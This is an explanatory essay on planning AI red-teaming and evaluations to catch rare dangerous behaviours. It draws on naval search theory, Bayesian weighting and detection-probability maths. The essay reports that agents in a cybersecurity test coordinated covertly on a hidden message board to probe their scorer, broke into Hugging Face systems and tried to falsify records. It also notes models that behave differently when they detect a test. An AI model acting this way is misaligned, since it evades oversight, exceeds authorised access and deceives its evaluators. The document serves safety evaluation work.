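# Allocating red-teaming and evaluation effort to find rare dangerous behaviours

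## What is being searched for, and why testing budgets run short

Evaluation and red-teaming are the two main ways of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous behaviour, such as helping a user build a weapon, breaking into computer systems or deceiving a supervisor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. Red-teaming is more adversarial, with a dedicated person, team or automated system searching for weaknesses, often by looking for inputs that provoke bad behaviour.

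*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the primary objective is to cover a model's entire "harm surface", but acknowledges that red-teaming has no coherent theoretical foundation. Full coverage is not achievable because the behaviour space (all the situations a model can be put in and what it may do in them) has no practical limit, while search effort (expert hours, queries and computing cost) is limited. Someone therefore has to decide where to direct the effort. This is hardest for failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations because, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes, it is often unclear how to find them.

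### Three kinds of rarity

A dangerous behaviour may be rare because few inputs trigger it. The model handles almost every request properly, but one unusual task or turn of phrase reliably sets the behaviour off. Most safety testing suits this case. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that existing work mainly varies the inputs and samples only one or a few responses to each.

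A behaviour may also be rare among the responses to a single input. Language models usually choose their words by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can yield 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get round the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 random responses per request, 74% had drawn at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so testing one response per request did not reveal the difference between the two models. The grader (the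 person or model that decides whether a response counts as an instance) was automated in this study. Over 10,000 tries, even a careful grader will wrongly flag some responses as harmful, which may inflate the higher figures.

Finally, a behaviour may depend on a condition that the tests do not reproduce. It might even be common once the model holds real passwords or works alongside other AI agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists tools, users, permissions, incentives and combinations of components among what benchmarks (standardised tests) may leave out. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects that it is being tested, may also behave differently when no test is under way.

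These differences affect how an evaluator should allocate queries. Suppose a behaviour appears in one response in 100,000 overall, and the evaluator can run 2,000 queries. The evaluator could try 2,000 different prompts once each (the broad plan) or 20 prompts 100 times each (the narrow plan). If one prompt in 100,000 always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do, the broad plan has a 2% chance of catching it and the narrow plan 0.02%, because repeating a harmless prompt gains nothing. If every prompt triggers it once in 100,000 responses, both plans have a 2% chance. If the behaviour needs a condition missing from the test environment, both plans fail regardless of the number of queries.

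### The mismatch of scale

If a behaviour occurs independently in one response in 100,000, the chance that 2,000 tests all miss it is 0.99999 to the power of 2,000, or about 98%, which leaves the 2% chance of seeing it. A million uses of the same model will produce the behaviour ten times on average. The evaluator would need about 69,000 tests to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

Real deployments are much larger than a million uses. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for deployed models. At one billion a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 occurrences daily. Nor must the danger sit in any one bad prompt: in their experiments the total risk over many queries could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability. (The same work proposes a way to forecast from small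 tests to large deployments.)

Brute-force sampling is possible only in favourable cases. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, enough for a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 to appear about 500 times per prompt. This was possible because the model was very small, the responses ran to at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a simple text-matching rule graded them. Testing an agent that works for hours, with an expert reading the record afterwards, costs vastly more per run, and a single dangerous act by such an agent can also matter most. Xun and colleagues cite OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test, and agents that tried to hack government websites during ordinary data retrieval.

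This arithmetic assumes that the tests are a random sample of the model's uses. If an evaluator can identify a kind of situation in which the behaviour is a thousand times as common, 2,000 tests of that kind will almost certainly show it. However, the failure rate in these targeted tests is not an estimate of how often the model fails in use.

### Finding, estimating and supporting a claim

An evaluator may want to find an instance of a behaviour, estimate how often it occurs, or support a claim that the model is safe. A test that works well for one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

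Almost any method can be used to find an instance of a dangerous behaviour. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each test to help choose the next. For every model with an available baseline, the system found more failures than replaying fixed prompts did, but the paper states that its results do not estimate failure rates in real deployment. The system directs its tests towards a model's weak spots, so its score depends on how it chooses tests as well as on the model. Jones and colleagues add that methods which optimise for a behaviour can find instances too rare ever to arise in practice, and can miss others by searching over the wrong kind of input.

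To estimate a rate, an evaluator needs a reference distribution (a stated population of inputs to which the rate applies) and a sample with a known relation to it. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), direct testing under a fixed reference distribution preserves the behaviour's true prevalence but loses resolution when the events are rare. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, which looks like such an estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines whether, and under what conditions, this figure measures a system's safety. It cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. *ProEval* (2026) uses separate mathematical methods to map where failures lie and to estimate average performance.

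A claim of safety needs tests that would probably have caught the behaviour had it been there. Developers may make such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, since flaws often escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between a harmful model and a safe one, not on how many attacks succeed. Kaur audited eight sets of evaluations on this basis and found them adequate for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

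### The search model and its origin

Search theory deals with problems like this. It is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources well. It divides the space to be searched into regions, called cells. Each region has a prior weight, which is the probability, before any searching, that the target is there. A detection function gives the probability that a given amount of effort in a region will find the target if it is there. The budget limits the total effort. In a naval search, a region might be a square of ocean, and effort might be measured in flying hours. For an evaluator, a region might be "coding tasks in which the agent can reach stored passwords", and effort might be measured in queries.

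The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), written for rescue planners, gives a search's chance of success as the chance that the target is in the area multiplied by the chance of detecting it if it is there. If these are 75% and 60%, the search has a 45% chance of success. Both probabilities matter, because a thorough search of the wrong place finds nothing. For a plan covering several regions, the planner adds up these products, and the best plan is the one with the largest total that the budget allows. Search effort has diminishing returns. As Morse stresses in *Search Theory* (1974), doubling the effort does not double the probability of finding the target, so beyond some point the next hour is better spent in a less likely region.

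The theory grew out of the hunt for enemy submarines in the Second World War. Philip Morse, a physicist, directed the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, whose first technical report, in May 1942, dealt with submarine search. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined in 1943 at Morse's invitation, and the Navy published his work on search in 1946, according to INFORMS's biography *Bernard O. Koopman*. That report was still confidential when Koopman (1957) openly published a reworked version of its third chapter in *The Theory of Search*. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, credits Koopman and colleagues with founding the subject, though many of its basic concepts were in place by spring 1942, before Koopman arrived. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

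Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases*, split the problem of search into the movements of searcher and target, the behaviour of the detecting instrument, and the overall chance of contact, including how to improve it by directing the search better. Movement at sea has no close counterpart in model testing, but the other two parts correspond directly to how good a test is and where to direct testing.

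### Bayes' rule in odds form

A search also produces information when it fails. The Coast Guard calls an empty search a "negative" clue, and Bayes' rule says how much such a clue is worth. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds describe belief before and after the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.

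Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A round of testing would flag a dangerous model 60% of the time and, because the grader makes mistakes, an acceptable one 5% of the time. If the round flags the model, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and the odds rise to 3, a probability of 75%. If the round flags nothing (a null result), the ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and the odds fall to about 0.105, a probability of 9.5%, which is roughly half the initial 20%.

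The same rule shows how little the 2,000 random tests reveal if "dangerous" means that the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses, "acceptable" means that it never occurs, and the grader is perfect. A null result has a 98% probability in the dangerous case and is certain in the acceptable case, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98. After spending the whole budget and getting a null result, the evaluator's suspicion falls only from 20% to 19.7%.

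### Where the analogy strains

A model's behaviour differs from a lost object in ways that make particular steps of an evaluation harder, and evaluators need to address each difficulty at the step where it arises.

A sunken submarine is one object in one place, so the search ends when it is found. A model may have many dangerous behaviours or none, and testers who find one learn little about any others. As late as 1986, Richardson listed multiple targets and false targets among the field's unsolved problems. Searchers are more familiar with the possibility that there is no target, since a Coast Guard search can begin with only a concern that an accident may have happened.

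The behaviour space also has no natural map. A rescue planner can enlarge the search area until it is sure to contain the survivors, but an evaluator can keep adding regions to a list and still miss the one that matters. Results for one request may not hold for similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators must set prior weights largely by judgement, and Richardson noted the lack of systematic methods for building them from conflicting opinions.

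The target may also react to the search. Morse contrasted the search for a child lost on a mountainside with a police search for a fugitive who keeps changing hiding places, and wrote in 1974 that the theory of searching for an active evader was only beginning. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test is more like the fugitive.

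## Dividing the behaviour space into regions and weighting them

A model's behaviour doesn't divide naturally into regions, so an evaluator has to choose the divisions before deciding where to test. Evaluators usually divide it by category of harm (cyberattacks, weapons advice, deception), deployment setting, available tools, task length and language of the request. An evaluator who divides by harm alone knows what to look for but not under what conditions to look for it. Tools and task length matter more for agents, since an instruction that is harmless in a chat may be dangerous when the model can open a file of passwords.

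### What makes a division useful

Tests within a region should have similar chances of revealing the behaviour. Suppose an evaluator treats "coding tasks" as one region and believes that each test there has about a 5% chance of revealing password misuse, if the agent is prone to it. Sixty tests should then find it about 95% of the time. But suppose the 5% is an average of two equally likely cases. Either the agent misuses passwords openly, and each test has a 10% chance of revealing it, or the agent always conceals the misuse, and each test has a 0.1% chance. Sixty tests will almost certainly catch open misuse but have only a 6% chance of catching concealed misuse. The overall chance of finding misuse is then 53%, not 95%, and more tests of the same sort would barely raise it. Open and concealed misuse need different tests, so they belong in different regions.

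The evaluator should also be able to test each region without testing the others. "Tasks in which a stored password would speed up the work" meets this requirement, but "tasks in which the model intends to deceive" does not, because nobody can set up a test by specifying the model's intentions. The evaluator must also be able to tell afterwards which region a test belonged to. If an agent finds a way onto the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline, the result belongs with the online tests.

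Regions should not overlap. A long coding task in French could count under length, tools or language, and without a rule for assigning such cases to one region, the evaluator may count the same risk twice.

### Coarse and fine divisions

Five categories of harm, three deployment settings, four levels of tool access, three task lengths and five languages make 900 combinations. A budget of 2,000 tests allows about two per combination. With five regions, each could have 400 tests, but every region would mix situations where tests have very different chances of success.

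Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, describes the same trade-off in terms of staff. Fifty hours of red-teaming could be split among fifty people who spend an hour each across many types of attack, or five experts who spend ten hours each on a single type. The broad plan covers more of the possible attacks, while the experts develop harder ones that can separate a robust model from a very robust one. The chapter recommends fixing the categories, and a minimum number of tests for each, in a written specification before testing starts. A minimum prevents the evaluator from neglecting a category, but it doesn't account for how likely each category is to contain a problem.

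A reasonable rule is to split a region only when the evaluator would test its parts differently, either because one part is more likely to contain the behaviour or because the behaviour is easier to detect there. Splitting for any other reason can distort the weights. An evaluator who lists cyberattacks and biological weapons as two regions and weights them equally gives each 50% of the total weight. If the evaluator then divides cyberattacks into five types and keeps the weights equal across regions, cyberattacks receive 83% of the total, even though the model hasn't changed.

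Topics may not be the best way to divide the behaviour space. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,664 tasks in mathematics, science, coding and similar subjects, and grouped the tasks mainly by which models failed them. Most of the groups cut across the original benchmarks. Saban then tested whether groups built from 17 models could help choose tasks for ranking the remaining model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks spread over the groups, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.81, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Choosing tasks at random gave 0.34, and spreading them over the original benchmarks gave 0.64. With 500 tasks, the groups did little better than random choice (0.82 against 0.80), while picking the most uncertain tasks gave 1.00. Good regions therefore matter most when few tests can be run. However, these were failures of ability,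 and dangerous behaviours may group differently.

### The search for the *Scorpion*

Each region needs a prior weight. The best-known example of weighting by judgement is the search for the *Scorpion*, a US nuclear submarine that disappeared in the Atlantic in May 1968. According to Samuelson, in *Search Theory Search research*, John Craven led the analysis group. Craven and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described ways the vessel might have been lost, and Henry Richardson, who wrote the 1986 survey of search theory, had the job of turning these scenarios into a map.

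Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the map was based on nine scenarios, each with a credibility weight, and that other people supplied both the scenarios and the weights. The analysts combined them by a Monte Carlo procedure, which simulates an uncertain event many times with random inputs. In such a procedure, each run picks a scenario with a probability equal to its weight, draws random values for whatever the scenario leaves open (such as course or speed), and marks where the wreck would come to rest. The share of runs ending in a cell of the map becomes that cell's prior weight. A few judgements about causes can therefore set the weights for a fine grid, without anyone having to judge each cell separately.

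The search was slow. The research ship *Mizar* left Norfolk, Virginia, on 2 June, towing a sled of instruments just above the sea floor. *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Stone, 2017) gives the final search area as 12 by 10 nautical miles. According to Samuelson, who drew on Stone's recollections, the sonar was poor, the team had trouble steering the sled, and the one sensor that worked well, a camera, had a short range. *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search Era* (Brundage, 1988), a history of the Naval Research Laboratory's searches, records that the camera photographed a bent piece of sheet metal. The team could not be sure that it came from the *Scorpion* and went to look elsewhere. After five months without success they returned to the area, and on 28 October they found a large section of the hull within 260 yards of the cell with the highest prior weight.

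As they searched, the analysts calculated a local effectiveness probability for each cell, which was the chance that the effort so far would have found the wreck if it were in that cell. They multiplied each cell's figure by its prior weight and added the results to get the search effectiveness probability, a single measure of progress for the whole operation.

Searchers had already used both measures in 1966 to look for the hydrogen bomb that fell into the sea off Palomares, Spain. A fisherman had reported where the bomb came down. According to Brundage, the *Mizar* searched one area near that spot without success and was halfway through another when the small submarine *Alvin* found the bomb a short distance to the south-east. The fisherman's report was valuable but imprecise, and such evidence justifies raising the weight over a neighbourhood rather than putting all of it on one point.

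### What one success can show

Koopman objected to subjective probabilities. In Samuelson's profile, Stone answers that the theory is hard to apply without them. Samuelson says that applying it without them is apparently impossible, because a lack of observations defines the problem.

The *Scorpion* result gives some support to the judgements behind the map. As an illustration, if the cells were one nautical mile square, a cell and a 260-yard border around it would cover about 1.6 square nautical miles, or 1.3% of the final search area. A cell chosen at random from that area would come within 260 yards of the wreck about once in 75 attempts, so the map probably contained some information.

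The wreck's closeness to the top cell does not show that the individual weights were accurate. The distance would have been the same whether that cell carried 5% of the weight or 50%, but those weights imply very different search plans. The case is also famous because it succeeded. Analysts applied similar methods to Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, and the authorities called off that search in January 2017 without finding the aircraft. Even with a good map, the *Scorpion* search was not quick. Brundage writes that "five months were wasted" and blames the low value that the searchers placed on the bent metal.

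Stone notes that complicated searches are usually one-of-a-kind events, since nobody can repeat a crash many times to learn where the wreckage tends to land. Evaluators, however, test many models, so they could write down their weights before each release and compare them with the problems found later. If regions with a 10% weight turn out to contain the behaviour about one time in ten, evaluators have reason to trust the weights. This check would be imperfect, because some problems are never found, but it would show whether an evaluator habitually overrates some regions.

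### Where the weights for a model come from

Past incidents are an obvious starting point, because models often share weaknesses. Saban used the record of the most similar model to predict which groups of tasks a model would fail, and scored 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions were worse for models with incomplete records. Saban also cites evidence that such predictions get worse when the new model is stronger than the old ones, as it usually is when a developer releases a leading model.

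Trends in a model's behaviour during training can also help evaluators decide which regions to weight more heavily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces behaviour in the July 2026 break-in to patterns that had grown during training. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, attempts to probe the limits of tools, searches for hidden evaluation files and unauthorised messages between agents all became more common. OpenAI believes the messaging began as a generalisation from training agents to work in teams. An evaluator who knew of these trends beforehand could have put more weight on tasks where agents share a server or that are too hard to finish honestly. Of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed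 with one another. Outside evaluators can use such evidence only if developers share it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists, among the questions for such investigations, whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

Experts have to use their judgement to combine these clues, and the *Scorpion* method suits the task. They may find it easier to say why a model might misbehave than to assign a probability to every region directly. Using several explanations also limits the damage if one is wrong. Andrew Song, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, cites the search for the submarine *Grayback* as a warning, because relying on a single source put the search area 160 kilometres from the wreck. The analysts who mapped the search for Air France flight 447 instead combined several accounts of the crash.

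The evaluator from earlier thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. In this example, the model is an office agent, and "dangerous" means that it sometimes uses access nobody authorised, such as a password it comes across. The evaluator lists four regions: tasks lasting more than an hour; shorter coding tasks with stored passwords within reach; other short tasks on outside websites; and remaining short tasks in languages other than English. The evaluator also gives weight to a fifth, "unlisted" region for behaviours that fit none of these. The experts then propose three explanations of how the model might have become dangerous, and leave some credibility for none of them being right. Each row of the table shows where the behaviour would probably lie if that row's explanation were true.

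| Explanation and its credibility weight | Long tasks | Coding with passwords | Web tasks | Other languages | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the previous model persists (40%) | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| New training taught the agent to get round obstacles (30%) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety training covered too few situations (20%) | 0% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| None of these (10%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
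| **Prior weight if the model is dangerous** | **25%** | **40%** | **15%** | **10%** | **10%** |

The weight for coding with passwords is 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 40%. These weights assume that the model is dangerous. Multiplying them by the 20% chance that it is gives 8% for coding with passwords, 5% for long tasks, 3% for web tasks, and 2% each for other languages and the unlisted region. The remaining 80% is the chance that the model is acceptable. The example also assumes that the behaviour lies in only one region. If it could lie in several, each region would need its own probability, and the figures would not have to add up to 100%.

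The weights do not dictate the split of the budget, which also depends on how well tests work in each region.

### Weights from a cheap first pass

An evaluator can also test everything lightly and use the results to decide where to test more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tried this on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. It used all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk categories drawn from policies. Each model answered every prompt five times, and 150 times in a separate run that showed what the light pass had missed.

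The overall rate of unsafe responses hardly differed between the two runs. For Qwen it was 7.50% in the light run and 7.54% in the deep one, and for Gemma it was 0.63% in both. But the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. The light run's five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate on this benchmark, but not to identify the prompts that could fail. Of the 4,923 prompts that drew no unsafe responses from Qwen in the light run, 790 (16.0%) drew at least one in the deep run. For Gemma it was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%).

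The researchers then tested whether they could have predicted these hidden failures. They trained a statistical model on the results of the light pass, using features of each prompt's wording and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. To make the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version of the model trained on no other prompt with the same intent. They then ranked the clean-looking prompts by predicted risk.

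For Qwen, the top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Of the 493 prompts in this tenth, 201 (40.8%) failed. Following up only these prompts would take about 74,000 responses instead of 738,000. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 40 of the 214 hidden failures (18.7%).

Much simpler methods did almost as well. One ranked each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed in the light pass. The top tenth of that ranking contained about 24% of Qwen's hidden failures and 17% of Gemma's. Another ranked each prompt by the share of the 20 prompts closest to it in meaning that had failed, and its top tenth contained about 23% and 18%. The study was not designed to show that the more elaborate model is reliably better. An evaluator who can't train a predictor could therefore get most of the benefit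 by testing prompts similar to known failures.

This supports drawing regions by similarity of meaning, at least on average. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change one prompt's risk by orders of magnitude, but this is compatible because a region can be risky overall while the prompts in it differ greatly in risk.

Relying on the ranking alone is risky because the top tenth missed about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's. Broadwater and Broadwater also warn that a low score does not establish safety. One author graded 200 responses by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 80% of them, so some of the hidden failures may be grading mistakes. A second benchmark of 313 prompts gives the ranking only weak support because it produced so few hidden failures. With no safety instruction, the top tenth caught 3 of 21.

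A more basic limit is that the predictor learns from failures found in the light pass, so it has nothing to learn from if that pass finds none. A failure likely to appear in 150 responses is also far more common than one that appears once in 100,000. The study does not show whether very rare failures also occur near common ones.

### The unlisted region

All these sources of weights favour behaviours that evaluators already know how to describe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test, shows how much a list of such behaviours can leave out. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Three outside researchers spent six days at the company and reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of the agents had found a way to communicate. These agents sent more than 70,000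 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this.

An evaluator could have listed "cheating on tests" and "breaking into outside systems" and still have missed this behaviour, because it arose between runs that the evaluators regarded as separate. Tests that each examine one agent alone can't reveal what hundreds of agents do together, no matter how many tests are run. A category on the list covers a behaviour only if the tests in that category can reproduce the conditions for it.

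Even people who knew about the break-in misjudged it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, describes five such mistakes. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or an authorised test of teamwork, and had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys. Cotra was also surprised that some agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks for the group, and that they tried to falsify records of their actions. An evaluator listing behaviours to test for before the event would have had less information.

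The obvious objection to an unlisted region is that its weight is arbitrary. Nobody can count possibilities they haven't thought of, and the 10% in the example could as easily have been 5% or 30%. The choice affects how much a search that finds nothing lowers the estimated risk. If the evaluator searched all four listed regions perfectly and found nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall from 20% to 2.4% with 10% of the weight unlisted, to 1.2% with 5%, and only to 7% with 30%.

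But leaving the region out gives it a weight of zero, which is the hardest figure to defend. The same perfect search would then reduce the estimated chance of danger to zero, as if the evaluator had certainly thought of everything. Bayes' rule could not correct this, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Evidence can change even an arbitrary 10%, and the evaluator can show how the conclusion would differ with 5% or 30%.

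Past incidents can make the figure less arbitrary. If 3 of the last 20 serious incidents fitted no region on evaluators' lists at the time, 15% would be a sensible starting point. Estimates from past incidents omit those that nobody noticed.

Some kinds of testing may reach the unlisted region even though the evaluator cannot aim at it. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes structured red-teaming, in which testers work through assigned categories, from unstructured red-teaming, in which they follow their own ideas under broad instructions. Unstructured work can uncover unexpected failures, but evaluators don't know what it covered until afterwards. Reading the full records of tests run for other purposes can also help. OpenAI reports that in late May, more than a month before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The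 leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know of the board or understand what the messages meant.

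## Measuring how likely a test is to reveal a behaviour that is there

Each region needs a detection function as well as a prior weight. The detection function, b(z), is the probability that searching the region with effort z will find the behaviour if it is there. An evaluator who overestimates b(z) will stop searching too soon and find a null result more reassuring than it should be.

### The exponential detection function

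Koopman derived the standard form of b(z) by imagining a search with no pattern, as *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) explains. A vessel moves across an area in straight segments of random length and direction, and its sensor detects anything within a strip of fixed width. The chance that a short segment passes over the target is the area it sweeps divided by the whole area. Because the segments are independent, this chance does not depend on where the vessel has already been.

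Let k be the chance of detection per unit of effort, and let Δz be a small extra amount of effort. The extra effort matters only if the search has not already succeeded, so

b(z + Δz) = b(z) + [1 − b(z)] × kΔz

Subtracting b(z) from both sides, dividing by Δz and letting Δz shrink towards zero gives the rate at which b grows:

db/dz = k[1 − b(z)]

With b(0) = 0, the solution is

b(z) = 1 − exp(−kz)

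The chance of a miss, exp(−kz), falls by the same proportion with each unit of effort. If 100 queries halve it, the next 100 halve it again.

A perfectly organised search does better than a random one. If a vessel has just enough time to sweep the whole area once, and its strips never overlap or leave gaps, it is certain to find the target. A random search of the same length covers some places twice and misses others, so it succeeds 63% of the time. Braga expects real searches to fall between the two, with navigation errors making them more like the random case, and so prefers the exponential formula as a conservative estimate. The formula also suits language models, because an evaluator can avoid repeating a prompt but can't easily tell whether two different prompts test the same weakness.

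When a test consists of queries, z is the number of queries. If each query independently has probability p of revealing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^z. This is the same formula with k = −ln(1 − p), which is almost equal to p when p is small. At p = 1%, 100 queries give a 63% chance of detection, 300 give 95% and 460 give 99%.

For expert hours, k is a rate per hour, and the evaluator has to estimate it from experience. If experts have found comparable flaws within ten hours about half the time, k is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.07, and 20 hours would give a 75% chance of finding the flaw. Independence is harder to defend for expert hours, because an expert may spend the first three hours learning the system, with almost no chance of success, or may run out of ideas after a day. Two experts with the same background may also try the same attacks.

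One way to check the formula is to record when each search first succeeds. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Helpful to a Fault*, using an automated attacker that tried to lead AI agents through harmful tasks step by step. For each task, the attacker could try up to ten strategies, each with up to ten turns of conversation. The share of tasks in which it has succeeded after a given number of strategies forms a "discovery curve", a measured version of b(z). The paper also defines a hazard, the chance that the next strategy works when all the earlier ones have failed. Under the exponential formula, the hazard stays constant. A rising hazard suggests that the attacker is learning, and a falling one suggests that it has already succeeded in the easy cases.

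Their results for one agent, Qwen3-Next, suggest that returns diminish faster than the formula predicts. Its score for carrying out harmful tasks was 67.8 when the attacker could try five strategies and 72.7 when the attacker could try ten. If the score had followed an exponential curve towards 100, it would have reached about 90 with ten strategies. The comparison is rough because the score gives credit for partly completed tasks and is not a detection probability.

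### When the detection rate varies

The exponential formula assumes a single value of k, but real prompts differ, and an average can hide how much. For example, two regions can both have an average elicitation probability of 1%, even if every prompt in the first has a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, while in the second one prompt in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none. The table shows how often 100 queries with randomly chosen prompts would find the behaviour in each region.

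| Use of the 100 queries | Every prompt at 1% | One prompt in ten at 10%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 times | 63% | 10% |
| 10 prompts, 10 times each | 63% | 49% |
| 100 prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |

Repeating one prompt in the uneven region fails to reveal the behaviour nine times in ten, because the evaluator has probably picked a prompt that never triggers it. A milder version of this problem occurs whenever k varies. Because the curve exp(−kz) is convex, the average chance of a miss is higher than the chance of a miss at the average k. A formula that Braga could call conservative is therefore too optimistic when the planner uses the average k.

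Spreading queries over new prompts removes this error when the variation is between prompts, but it does not help when the evaluator is unsure about the whole region, as with the agent that may conceal its misuse of passwords in every coding task.

Naval searchers faced this second problem with sensors whose performance they did not know in advance. Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, treated the width of the strip that a sensor covers as an unknown quantity with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers. If k has a gamma distribution with shape a and mean a/r, the average chance of a miss is

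(r / (r + z))^a

If a = 1 and r = 100, the average k is again 0.01. If k were known to be exactly 0.01, 460 queries would leave a 1% chance of a miss. When k is uncertain, the same 460 queries leave an 18% chance, and reducing that chance to 1% takes 9,900 queries.

In the worst case, the tests may be unable to work at all, because they lack the right conditions or because the model recognises them. If c is the chance that the tests can work, then

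b(z) = c × [1 − exp(−kz)]

and no budget will raise detection above c. An evaluator who is 70% sure that a test environment reproduces the right conditions can never claim more than 70% detection from it.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

Elicitation probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the beta distribution is a common choice for quantities of that kind. It has two parameters, α and β. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it to calculate how many harmful requests will still have failed after N attempts at each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* gives the expected share as

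Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)], which for large N is close to [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The share falls as a power of N, which is far slower than an exponential. The exponent α reflects how many requests have a probability close to zero. The more there are, the smaller α is and the slower the decline.

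Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, which makes the average probability of success 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, 57% of the requests have never succeeded, and after 10,000 attempts 7% have not. If every request had a probability of exactly 1%, these shares would be 37% and practically zero. With α = 0.5, halving the share of requests that have never succeeded takes four times as many attempts.

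*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in experiments on mathematics problems and 159 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For each prompt, results over repeated attempts followed the exponential formula, but the average over prompts followed a power law because many prompts had very small chances of success on a single attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It lacked this tail of prompts with small chances of success, and its average did not follow a power law, so an evaluator should check the pattern for each model.

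Broadwater and Broadwater's tests show how misleading an average can be. About 7.5% of Qwen's responses were unsafe. If every prompt had matched that rate, sampling five responses per prompt would have found at least one unsafe response for 32% of the prompts, and sampling 150 would have found one for nearly all of them. The actual figures were 14% and 27%, because most prompts were much safer than the average and a minority were much worse.

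An evaluator can fit a curve to such data to estimate what a larger budget would find, but the estimate depends most on the prompts whose chance of triggering the behaviour is least certain. A prompt that has failed to trigger it in 100 attempts might have a probability of one in 1,000, one in a million or zero.

### Positive controls

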